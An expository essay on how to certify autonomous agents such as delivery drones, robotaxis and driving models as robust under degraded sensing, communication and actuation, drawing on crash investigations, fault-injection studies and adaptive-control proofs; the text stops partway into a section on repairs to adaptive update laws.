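# Certifying the robustness of autonomous agents in degraded conditions before deployment

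## What would a certificate of robustness have to say?

A robustness certificate is a formal decision that a system will keep to a stated limit, usually a safety limit, when conditions get worse than normal. Aviation authorities have made similar decisions about aircraft for decades. Autonomous agents, which choose and carry out actions without a person approving or continuously watching each one, are harder to certify. They include delivery drones, driverless taxis, inspection robots and software agents that work through tasks on a computer. Many contain components that learned their behaviour from data. Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, point out that such components may not behave the same way twice and come without formal guarantees, which complicates every step of certification.

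Engineers can gather evidence of robustness by building controllers that retune themselves during operation (adaptive control), training the learned parts on corrupted data (robust training), testing the system, proving properties of it mathematically, or adding a component that checks during operation whether the safety assumptions still hold (a runtime monitor). These methods support quite different claims, so engineers have to decide what form the certificate's claim will take before they choose a method.

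### What goes missing with the pilot

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones at the company's test range in Oregon shut off their motors in mid-air, the first at 217 feet and the second, four minutes later, at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) traces both crashes to faulty readings from lidar, a sensor that measures height by bouncing laser pulses off the ground. These readings caused the software to register a landing. The previous model also had two metal switches that pressed in on contact with the ground, and its software registered a landing only when two of the three sensors agreed. People familiar with the drone thought this backup might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called that claim misleading and said it had found other ways to replicate the switches' function.

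Whichever account of the switches is right, a pilot on board would not have needed them, because anyone looking out from 217 feet up would have seen that the aircraft was not on the ground. An operator who checked a screen once a minute would not have helped, since a fall from that height takes about four seconds. A person who watches continuously makes checks that nobody wrote into the specification, and removing the person removes those checks.

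Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, define the "semantic gap" as the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified. They attribute this gap partly to handing decisions from people to machines that lack a person's grasp of context. Engineers therefore have to design a drone to notice a failed sensor and choose a safe response, and they need evidence before takeoff that it can do both.

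### The conditions themselves

Degraded conditions are those in which sensing, communication, actuation or the surroundings are worse than normal. They fall roughly into five classes:

- A disturbance is an outside influence on the system's motion or task. A gust pushes a drone sideways.
- Sensor degradation means that an instrument gives poorer readings than it should. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* describes Amazon's concern, after flights in the Arizona desert, that dust was interfering with its drones' altitude sensors.
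- Interference is a corruption of the signals a system relies on, by accident or on purpose. A jammer near the route drowns out the satellite navigation signal.
- Lost communication cuts the system off from its operator or from other machines. A drone flies behind a hill and the radio link drops.
- Actuators (motors, brakes, control surfaces) wear out or fail. A motor with a bad bearing delivers less thrust than the controller commanded.

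Degraded conditions are not sharply defined, and several can occur at once. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, sorted problems with a car's camera into five groups by origin, from lens misalignment at the factory to electromagnetic interference from the rest of the vehicle. They gave each factor two or three possible states and removed contradictory combinations, which left 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations in the five groups. Multiplied together, these give about 81 million situations for a single camera. No test programme covers that many, so someone has to choose a range of conditions and write it down.

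Robustness means keeping a stated safety or performance property over a stated range of conditions. Burton and McDermid apply the word only to foreseen events and use "resilience" for the ability to absorb unforeseen ones. That distinction seems right for a certificate, because reviewers can't assess evidence about a condition that nobody has named.

### Checking, examining, deciding

In NASA's systems engineering glossary, verification is proof that a product complies with its specification ("Did I build the product right?"), and validation is proof that it accomplishes its intended purpose ("Am I building the right product?"). Outsiders tend to confuse the two. Suppose a drone's specification reads "cut the motors when the lidar shows ground contact". Software that does exactly this passes verification, but it will drop the aircraft out of the sky at the first false reading. Validation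 testing, which means running the system in simulation or reality to see whether it does what its use requires, may expose the mistake, but only if someone thinks to include false readings in the tests. SEBoK's *System Validation*, from an online guide to systems engineering, defines the purpose of validation as confidence in the intended use "under specific operational conditions", so the value of that confidence depends heavily on which conditions are chosen.

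An auditor examines both the evidence someone else produced and how they produced it. In NASA's functional configuration audit, auditors review test results to check that the product met the requirements in its approved baseline.

Certification is the formal decision, based on reviewed evidence, that a system meets stated requirements. *Mastering Systems Integration; Terminology* (Muller, 2025) describes it as the act of an independent agency. A manufacturer can verify and validate its own drone, but independence matters more for the audit and the decision because the manufacturer has an interest in the outcome.

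### A decision is different from a theorem

Researchers also use "certificate" to mean a mathematical guarantee, which causes confusion. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) is a typical case. Its main deployment result is a theorem about a controller with a safety margin: with at least a chosen probability, the risk of breaking a safety condition at the next control step stays within a set limit at every step of the run. Proving this doesn't require anyone to approve the controller, and the theorem would still be valid if no aircraft satisfied its assumptions.

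A certifying body has to decide whether the certificate's assumptions describe the actual aircraft, and whether the public should accept the remaining risk. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes the "reality gap", the mismatch between models, simulations and physical systems, as a major obstacle. Measurements of the aircraft can narrow this gap, but a theorem about a model cannot close it by itself.

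Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a two-step procedure. First, an authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the set of inputs over which it must hold. Statistical tests then bound the system's true failure rate, and the system passes if the bound does not exceed the limit. They compare the first step to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility, and they insist that engineering cannot determine the acceptable probability. Levy and Perl say the most critical weakness is the assumption that the network's confidence in its most likely wrong answer follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) when the inputs are perturbed. This assumption sometimes fails. They also concede that if the authority picks the wrong set of inputs, the certificate may show compliance with a flawed measure. Their braking example is a proof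 of concept rather than a test of a real car.

### Why "robust to bad weather" will not do

Suppose a manufacturer asks an authority to certify that its drone is "robust to bad weather". The drone flies its route in drizzle but crashes in hail, and the manufacturer replies that it never meant hail. Levy and Perl want a certificate that a re-test can either confirm or refute. No re-test could refute this one, because its wording doesn't specify which weather it covers. It would need six additions to meet their standard.

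A certificate has to define "robust" as a property an inspector can measure, such as distance from a route or time to stop. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define a failure as any violation of the specification, so an inspector cannot count failures without a measurable property.

A certificate of robustness needs to state the range of conditions in which engineers declare the system fit to operate, which they call its operational domain. It has to define "weather" by setting limits on wind speed, rainfall rate, temperature and visibility. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) show in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* that a vague term can easily hide a hazard. An office robot's domain might include "walls" and "doors", but lidar can miss a translucent wall, so the description has to include the material too. A shuttle bus's domain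 needs separate entries for "children" and "adults". They also warn that too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

It needs a longest duration. Some errors accumulate, so a fault that does no harm for five seconds can be fatal after five minutes.

A certificate of robustness has to state a permitted failure probability and its unit. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, separates failures per unit of time, which suit a system that works continuously, from failures per demand, which suit one that has to respond when called on. Levy and Perl mix the two in their braking example. They take a limit of one in a billion per operating hour from aviation and compare it with the probability that a perturbed image fools the network. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If each image carried an independent one-in-a-billion chance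 of a dangerous error, the system would fail about once in 10,000 hours, far more often than the limit of once in a billion hours.

A certificate needs both a bound on the drone's failure probability and a confidence level, which are easy to confuse. The confidence level describes the strength of the evidence for the bound. "At most one failure in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence" means that the method used to calculate the bound gives a false one no more than five times in a hundred. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) explains that both numbers are necessary because a finite number of samples can never establish a probability with certainty, so the practical guarantee is a bound that holds with a stated confidence.

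Last, the certificate must describe what happens outside the range. Hawkins and colleagues make this a separate claim in the safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use), because a system can leave its operational domain without anyone planning it. The usual solution is a fallback, a simpler behaviour that aims to bring the system to a minimal risk condition (a stable state such as stopped or landed) when normal operation is no longer possible. A runtime monitor has to detect the boundary in time for the fallback to work.

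Even a complete claim covers only the system examined. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which deals with chains of software agents, defines a certificate as a reliability bound together with its assumptions and scope. Under this definition, a certificate does not transfer to an upgraded model. The same caution applies to aircraft. According to Claims Journal, US accident investigators found that the Amazon drones' sensors failed after a software update.

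### Every condition, or nearly every condition

A worst-case claim is that the property holds for every condition in the range C, so a single counterexample refutes it. A probabilistic claim is that if conditions follow the distribution D, the property fails with probability at most p. Because this claim allows for some failures, a counterexample does not refute it on its own.

A network can have high probabilistic robustness but almost no worst-case robustness. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding random perturbations during training improved a network's probabilistic robustness but left its worst-case robustness near zero. For example, an image classifier may correctly handle all but a tiny fraction of random smudges, while an attacker who searches for a smudge that causes an error finds one every time.

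Worst-case claims are stronger, and they can be made without knowing how often each condition occurs. However, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes worst-case methods, including those of robust control, as overly conservative and argues for robustness to most perturbations instead of all of them. For example, a drone that must survive every combination of gust, dust and motor wear in C may be too heavy to carry a parcel.

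The probabilistic claim depends on getting the distribution D right. Gusts on a sheltered test range do not follow the same distribution as gusts between tower blocks, so a failure probability measured in one place may be badly wrong in the other. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses the case where the distribution is unknown by seeking a conservative estimate of the risk. This helps more with natural disturbances than with an adversary, who chooses the moment and the signal and has no reason to follow last year's statistics. Zhao accordingly ties worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety and reliability, and Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from their certificate. Either form of claim can be used for wind, but only the worst-case form seems defensible for a jammer.

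### A drone without satellites

A delivery drone normally finds its position from navigation satellites. When it loses the signal, it has to estimate how far it has moved by adding up the small accelerations its accelerometers measure. Its operator wants a certificate that covers these gaps in the signal.

| Part of the claim | For the drone |
| --- | --- |
| Property | The drone stays within 50 m of its route's centre line |
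| Range of conditions | No satellite positioning; gusts up to 12 m/s |
| Longest duration | 60 seconds per loss of positioning |
| Permitted failure probability | At most p per loss of positioning |
| Confidence | At least C, in percent |
| Outside the range | Emergency landing, which takes 15 seconds |

The full claim is that whenever the drone loses satellite positioning for up to 60 seconds, in gusts of up to 12 m/s, it stays within 50 m of its route's centre line, with a failure probability of at most p per loss, at confidence C. If the loss lasts longer, the drone makes an emergency landing inside the same corridor. If the gusts are stronger, it also lands, but the claim does not cover where.

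The values of p and C are left open for the authority to choose. The operator has to supply two more numbers. The first is the tracking error, the distance between the planned path and the position that the drone's own navigation computes, which is at most 8 m in gusts up to the limit. The second is the accelerometer bias, a constant error in the measured acceleration, which is at most 0.02 m/s², or about a five-hundredth of gravity. Even an error this small accumulates in the position estimate while the satellites are missing. Both bounds are assumptions about the hardware, and an aircraft with a worn accelerometer may exceed the second without any outward sign.

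If both limits hold without exception, the operator can try for a worst-case claim and set p to zero. Otherwise, p has to account for the aircraft and days for which they don't hold. The table also leaves out when the emergency landing must begin. The drone cannot predict whether a loss of signal will last 20 seconds or 20 minutes, and it needs 15 seconds to land.

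## How do autonomous systems fail when their sensors degrade?

An autonomous system turns measurements into movement in several steps. Perception software converts raw readings into objects and distances. A state estimator combines these with earlier readings to work out where the system is and how fast it is moving. A planner chooses what to do next, and a controller carries out the plan through motors, brakes or control surfaces. A bad reading enters at the first step and causes harm through the system's movement, but its effect can grow or shrink a great deal in between.

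The delivery drone's position error grows after it loses its satellite signal. Its navigation software adds up acceleration to get speed and then speed to get distance, so a constant accelerometer error b becomes a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. At the operator's limit of 0.02 m/s², that is 1 m after 10 seconds and 4 m after 20. The controller can't correct the drift because it steers by the same wrong estimate, so the drone flies off course while the tracking error in the flight log stays small.

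When software reduces a measurement to a yes-or-no decision, a measurement error can immediately cause a catastrophic failure. In the Amazon drone crashes, faulty lidar readings led the software to classify the drones as landed, and the motors stopped.

Errors can also shrink, because a planner that uses new sensor readings several times a second can correct a bad first decision, and a system with several sensors can ignore one that has failed. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra et al., 2025) tested this kind of sensor selection in driving simulators. The agents used a world model, a learned model that predicts what the sensors will show next. When noise or glare corrupted some of the sensors, the agent switched to the combination whose readings were closest to the prediction, and it generally kept more of its performance than agents without the method.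 However, at least one sensor stayed clean in every multi-sensor test, whereas fog can degrade every sensor on a car that has only cameras.

### One fault, followed stage by stage

A robot's success rate doesn't show where an error grew between sensing and action. *Beyond Task Success* (Lee and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of sensor faults at four points inside a simulated robot that manipulates a drawer. The robot's planning software, DINO-WM, encodes camera images as lists of numbers and predicts how those numbers would change under many candidate sequences of actions. It then picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to an image of the goal.

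Lee and Zhang ran the same 50 tasks with clean images and with each of ten synthetic faults. Five faults degraded the images: low light, overexposure, motion blur, a masked patch and water drops on the lens. The other five disrupted the timing of the images. One dropped 40 percent of new frames at random, two replaced a single frame in the planner's recent history with an older one, and two delayed every image by 5 or 10 steps.

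They measured how far each fault shifted the encoder's output, in units of the change produced by one normal step. They then fed identical actions to the clean and faulty versions and measured what share of the shift remained in the predictions. To test the planner, they ranked 300 candidate sequences using clean images and checked where the top one ranked with faulty images. Finally, they let the robot act and counted successes.

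| Fault | Share of the shift left in the predictions | Median rank of the clean winner, out of 300 | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 1 | 60% |
| Low light | 0.054 | 1 | 52% |
| Overexposure | 0.083 | 1 | 50% |
| 5-step delay | 0.326 | 32 | 66% |
| 10-step delay | 0.705 | 89.5 | 66% |

Low light and overexposure shifted the encoded image by 1.4 and 2.2 normal steps, respectively. The prediction stage removed nearly all of this shift, and the planner usually still chose the same plan, but the robot completed fewer tasks. When images were delayed, the planner's ranking of plans changed drastically, but the robot completed slightly more tasks.

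Every 95 percent confidence interval for the change in success rate included zero, so the results don't show that delay helps. On 50 tasks, a fall in success rate from 60 to 52 percent is a net loss of four tasks. Lee and Zhang therefore don't claim that any single fault is harmful or harmless. They suggest that different action sequences can reach the same goal and that replanning may correct early mistakes, but their experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

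Pooling the faults shows a clearer pattern. The robot completed 30 tasks with clean images, and repeating each task under five picture faults and five timing faults gives 150 runs for each kind. The robot failed in 32 of the runs with picture faults and 4 of the runs with timing faults. Because the runs reuse the same 30 tasks, this is weaker evidence than 150 separate tasks would be. Picture faults made the final position worse in 85 runs and timing faults in 79, but it got worse by at least 40 mm in 32 runs with picture faults and only 3 with timing faults.

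Replacing an earlier frame in the planner's history with a stale one moved the encoded history by almost exactly as much as replacing the latest frame, 0.79 of a normal step. When the earlier frame was replaced, 4 percent of the shift remained in the predictions and the clean winner kept its median rank of 1. When the latest frame was replaced, 57 percent remained and the median rank fell to 19. Random frame loss had little effect by comparison, apparently because it seldom affected the latest frame. Dropped frames entered the planner's history in 46 tasks but replaced the latest frame in only 21. A certificate that covers "40 percent frame loss" is therefore of little use unless it also specifies which frames the planner is using when the loss occurs.

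Results for one model also transfer poorly to another. Lee and Zhang tested DINO-WM and LeWM, a world model with a different design, on a second task, moving a cube. They gave each model only the cases it could solve with clean images. In low light, DINO-WM still solved 8 of 17 and LeWM solved 2 of 15. The samples are tiny, but a certifier with evidence for one model would have no good reason to apply it to the other.

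### A small average and large deviations

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both at NVIDIA, ran a much larger test on Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters. The model takes in images from several cameras and produces a planned path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds, along with a sentence explaining the plan. They gave it 1,996 recorded driving scenes, first clean and then with each of eight perturbations: four levels of random noise, two levels of fog, a darkened image and a brightened one.

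The first measure of error, average displacement error, is the mean distance between the planned path and the path the car took in the recording. The second, deviation, compares the model's plan from the clean images with its plan from the perturbed images.

| Perturbation | Average displacement error | Scenes with a deviation above 5 m | Explanations that changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.00 m | – | – |
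| Noise, level 10 | 2.01 m | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| Noise, level 30 | 2.07 m | 48.5% | 35.0% |
| Dense fog | 2.09 m | 47.3% | 33.8% |
| Noise, level 50 | 2.16 m | 61.0% | 45.4% |
| Noise, level 70 | 2.30 m | 70.6% | 52.7% |

Under the heaviest noise, the average error relative to the recorded path rose by only 30 cm, while 70.6 percent of the plans deviated from the clean plan by more than 5 m. Both can be true because the error measures distance but not direction. If the clean plan runs 2 m to the left of the recorded path and the noisy plan 2 m to the right, each has an error of 2 m, although the plans are 4 m apart. The average also doesn't show how the error is distributed across scenes. A rise of 30 cm could mean 30 cm in every scene, or no change in nine scenes out of ten and 3 m in the tenth, and only the second is likely to put a car into oncoming traffic.

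A deviation above 5 m doesn't necessarily mean that a car would cross several lanes at highway speed, although Priyadershi and Frtunikj write that it is enough to do so. The largest deviations may be. They define the deviation as a norm over the whole path, the square root of the summed squared gaps between the clean and perturbed plans at each point. A plan shifted by 0.625 m at all 64 points therefore has a deviation of √64 × 0.625 = 5 m, and a car could make that shift without leaving its lane. The published averages confirm that the deviation can't be a typical gap between the two plans. If the clean plans lie 2.00 m from the recorded path on average and the perturbed ones at most 2.30 m, the two sets can't be more than 4.30 m apart on average, but the mean deviation over all perturbed runs works out at about 10 m.

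It is also uncertain how much of the deviation comes from the noise, because the model picks its words partly at random. The study fixed the random seed, which makes each run repeatable, but a tiny change in the image can still lead the model to a different and perhaps equally good plan. Comparing two clean runs with different seeds would show how large this ordinary variation is.

A certificate should use a measure that would reflect an accident, such as the share of runs in which the car leaves its lane. This experiment could not measure that share because it was open-loop. The model planned once from each corrupted scene and the plan was never executed, so errors could not accumulate over successive frames, nor could the model recover from them.

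### Explanations under heavy noise

A driving model's explanations of its own behavior can help catch such errors to some extent. The mean deviation was 4.1 m when a perturbation left the explanation unchanged word for word, and 21.8 m when the explanation changed. The larger figure is equivalent to a gap of about 2.7 m at every point of the path. Of the changed explanations, 98.9 percent involved a different action or a different object, so few were just rewordings.

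A change in the model's explanation becomes a less reliable warning of path errors as noise increases. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treated a changed explanation as an alarm and counted how many of the path deviations above 5 m it caught. Under the mildest noise, it caught 78.7 percent, with false alarms in 4.1 percent of the remaining scenes. Under the heaviest noise, it caught 63.3 percent, and false alarms rose to 27.1 percent. Even where the explanation stayed the same under heavy noise, the mean deviation was 8.6 m. They suspect that the model's text generator falls back on common phrases when the image provides little information, so the explanation stays fluent even when the path is wrong.

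In one example, the model no longer detected the car in front, and its instruction changed from keeping distance from that car to continuing to drive because nothing needed attention. It used phrases like "the lane ahead is clear" with no more sign of doubt for corrupted images than for clean ones. An engineer reading the log afterwards would find a sensible reason given for a dangerous plan. The alarm also needs a clean image for comparison, which a car in fog doesn't have.

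With clean images, the model's error was lowest when it was following another vehicle, at 1.75 m, but this was also among the situations in which noise did the most damage. At least for this model, good performance in clear weather is therefore poor evidence of good performance in fog. None of six standard filters gave a statistically significant improvement when applied to the images first, and filtering increased the deviation in scenes where it had been small.

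### Glare, fog and dust in Tesla's cars

Crash investigations have also found systems that lost track of the vehicle ahead and gave no warning. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road and takes over when necessary. Because it needs this supervision, it falls outside the definition of an autonomous agent, and its crashes can't be counted as crashes of driverless cars. It is still relevant because it has to detect when its cameras can no longer see well enough, and according to the US regulator it repeatedly failed to do so.

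US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly examines their driving systems after they are on the road. It opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024 and published its findings in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone, and it added software to detect degraded camera views. In the crashes the agency reviewed, this software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

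An alert one second before impact is nearly useless. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and braking hard at 7 m/s² needs about 64 m to stop. When the alert comes, the obstacle is only 30 m away, and the car will cover much of that distance while the driver reacts.

Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a new method of reading the cameras, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked the agency to keep marked parts of the company's data on eight incidents confidential, so outsiders can't check much of its evidence.

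Even by Tesla's estimate, the update would probably have made no difference in six of the nine crashes. Tesla estimated only that it might have affected the other three, not that it would have prevented them. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars.

The nine crashes show that the failure happens in ordinary weather, but they are not enough to calculate a failure rate. Nobody outside Tesla knows how often the software encountered glare or fog and handled it correctly. Tesla also told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which the agency thinks may have led to under-reporting.

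The agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. In the opening document, under the same title, NHTSA extended the scope to about 3.2 million cars, added six recent incidents for review, and said its concern covers both the original detection software and later updates. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, made 24 requests to Tesla. Several concern how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, to alert the driver, and to disengage. Another concerns Tesla's 2024 decision to turn the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. The agency also asked whether public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk were accurate, including Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", which amounts to an unlimited operational domain that nobody could certify.

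NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests. On 13 September, the technology site ixbt.com still described the investigation as under way in *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026). The article mainly covers at least 43 videos, found by NBC, of Tesla owners sleeping or otherwise distracted with the system on. Even an early alert might not have helped those drivers, and a car with no driver has nobody to alert, so its software would have to both detect the poor visibility and respond to it.

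### A working camera over bare sand

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter had to fly itself because radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. It estimated its motion by tracking features on the ground, such as pebbles, from one image of its downward-facing camera to the next. On its last flight, in January 2024, it was above rippled sand with very few features to track, and it landed hard enough to break its rotor blades. NASA's investigators concluded that the most likely cause was a navigation error from this lack of features, which left the helicopter moving sideways too fast when it touched down.

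They had to reconstruct the event from limited data, so their conclusion is only "most likely". If it is right, the camera did not fail. Checks for a dead pixel, a dirty lens or a missing frame would have passed, because the images accurately showed terrain that was useless for navigation. A certificate therefore needs evidence that the position estimate is good, because healthy sensors do not guarantee it.

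### One power cut, many stopped cars

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) cites nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, a figure city officials took from Waymo's data. The number of cars may have been lower, because a car can stop more than once. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 instances, and SFCTA records that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

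The cars' sensors were working during the blackout. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars' software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe. These requests caused few problems early in the blackout, but by the evening cars were waiting in the road for answers. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, that the volume of requests had overloaded the remote staff.

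Queues of this kind get worse suddenly once requests arrive faster than the remote staff can answer them. If the staff can answer 20 requests a minute, they can keep up with 19, but at 25 the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. This may be why the confirmation checks worked in smaller outages, as Waymo says they did. They would also have worked in a test of one car at one dark intersection.

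Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. That seems right, but certification still has to cover the problem. If a car needs a quick answer from a person to behave safely, its safety depends partly on how many people are available. City dispatchers also had trouble getting through to the company. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* mentions a wait of 53 minutes.

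A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes stopped robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and notes that a company that treats each car as independent may have difficulty clearing such a jam. The same assumption can mislead a certifier, because fleets with the same failure probability per car can fail in very different ways. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stalling on a given day. If the causes are unrelated, about one car stalls each day and a tow truck deals with it. If a single shared cause stalls them all, the whole fleet stops at once, on average once every 1,000 days.

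Waymo paused its service during the outage and has since updated its cars with information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests in the next blackout, but it wouldn't necessarily help in a different emergency. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

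### Four failures in the drone's certificate

The delivery drone is certified to stay within 50 m of its route's centre line during a loss of satellite positioning. Leaving that corridor is a wrong output, and the certified claim covers it, provided the evidence counts every excursion. An average distance from the line would hide excursions, as the average displacement error did for the driving model.

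Undetected degradation is harder for a certificate to cover. The claim applies "whenever the drone loses satellite positioning", but the emergency landing depends on the software detecting that loss. A jammer may distort the signal without blocking it, giving the receiver a plausible but wrong position. The drone then keeps navigating by that position and never starts to count the 60 seconds. The certificate needs a separate limit on the probability that the software misses the loss, based on tests in which the signal degrades gradually or misleadingly as well as ones in which it vanishes.

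Late detection uses up some of the time the certificate allows. The accelerometer error starts to accumulate when the good signal ends, whether or not the software has detected the loss. If detection takes five seconds, only 55 of the 60 seconds remain, so the certificate has to state a maximum detection time and the manufacturer has to measure how long detection takes.

The table doesn't cover simultaneous failures, because p is a probability for one drone and one loss of positioning. A single jammer could block the signal to every drone over a district. The drones would then all drift together and might all begin emergency landings within the same minute, some in crossing corridors. The operator would have to show how many drones can lose positioning at once before they endanger one another or overwhelm the people recovering them, and the authority would have to limit the number in the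 air.

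## Do adaptive control and robust training make a system certifiable?

The delivery drone's certificate depends on its tracking error staying within 8 m in gusts of up to 12 m/s. A worn motor or a badly loaded parcel could push the error past that limit. Engineers can prepare for such changes with adaptive control, which retunes the controller in flight, or with robust training before deployment.

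Either method may make the drone more robust, but using it doesn't show that the drone is robust enough. The authority still needs to know how large the error can get, and over what range of conditions. Adaptive control comes with mathematical proofs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field back seven decades, and much of the field's theory concerns stability. How far those proofs can support a certificate depends on what they assume and what they leave out.

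### A fixed controller and one that adapts

Let x be a small deviation from steady flight, u the controller's command, and x′ the rate at which x changes. A very simple model of the aircraft is

x′ = θx + u

where θ is a number that depends on the airframe. If θ is positive, a deviation grows unless the controller acts.

Suppose engineers know that θ lies between −2 and 2. The fixed rule u = −3x then gives x′ = (θ − 3)x, and the number in brackets lies between −5 and −1, so every deviation dies away for every θ in that range. This claim covers the worst case within a stated range, and an inspector can check it with one line of algebra. The rule can fail outside that range. If damage raises θ to 4, then x′ = x and the deviation grows exponentially.

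An adaptive controller doesn't need the range in advance. In model-reference adaptive control, engineers first write down how they would like the aircraft to behave. This is the reference model:

x_m′ = −a·x_m + a·r

Here r is the pilot's or planner's command, and a is a positive number that sets how fast the aircraft should follow it. If θ were known, the command u = −θx − ax + ar would make the aircraft match the model. Since θ is unknown, the controller uses an estimate θ̂ in its place:

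u = −θ̂x − ax + ar

Write e = x − x_m for the tracking error and φ = θ̂ − θ for the error in the estimate. Subtracting the model from the aircraft gives e′ = −ae − φx. The controller can measure e but not φ, and it adjusts its estimate by the update law

θ̂′ = γex

where γ, the adaptation gain, sets the speed of adjustment.

To show that this works, engineers use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that plays the role of energy: it is never negative, and it is zero only when all the errors are zero. Here they choose

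V = ½e² + φ²/(2γ)

Its rate of change is V′ = ee′ + φθ̂′/γ = −ae² − φxe + φex. The update law was chosen so that the last two terms cancel, leaving V′ = −ae². So V never rises, and its starting value limits how large either error can get. The total of ae² over all time can't exceed that starting value either. Since this total is finite and, for a bounded command, e can't change arbitrarily fast, the tracking error must shrink to zero.

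The proof doesn't limit how long this takes. It also doesn't show that θ̂ approaches θ, because φ has dropped out of V′. If the aircraft starts with no tracking error, the best bound the proof gives for the early part of the flight is |e| ≤ |φ(0)|/√γ. When γ is 1, an initial estimate that is wrong by 4 allows a tracking error of up to 4. The inspector can't evaluate that bound without knowing how wrong the initial estimate might be.

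### A steady wind and a slow motor

A disturbance d, such as wind, whose size never exceeds D changes the equation to x′ = θx + u + d, and the same calculation gives V′ = −ae² + ed. V still falls while the tracking error is larger than D/a, but it may rise once the error is smaller than that. No term in V′ limits φ, so the proof no longer bounds the estimate.

The failure is easy to produce with a drone that holds position (r = 0) in a steady wind (d = 0.5), with a = 1, γ = 1, θ = 1 and a correct first estimate. The reference model stays at zero, so e = x and the update law becomes θ̂′ = x². This is never negative, so the estimate can only go up. The deviation settles near d/(a + φ), so it shrinks as the estimate gets worse. It falls from near 0.5 to about 0.045 after half an hour, which would look in the flight log as if the controller was learning.

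But real motors take time to respond. Suppose thrust follows the command through two lags of a tenth of a second each, which the model leaves out. A standard stability test then shows that the feedback gain, θ̂ + a, must stay below 16.2. The gain starts at 2, reaches 12 after half an hour, and crosses the limit after about 78 minutes. The drone then begins to oscillate, which increases x² and makes the gain climb even faster. A 30-minute test flight would miss this problem, because tracking would be at its best when the flight ended.

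Control engineers know this danger mainly from a counterexample by Rohrs, in which the controlled system has dynamics missing from the adaptive controller's model. Researchers proposed several answers in the 1980s and 1990s, according to *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013). Most were qualitative or local (valid only near a given starting point), and many needed a command signal that kept varying enough to reveal the unknown parameters, which a delivery drone flying straight along its route doesn't provide.

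### Repairs that need a number

The usual repairs change the update law so that the estimate can't drift forever. Each one requires the engineer to supply a number.

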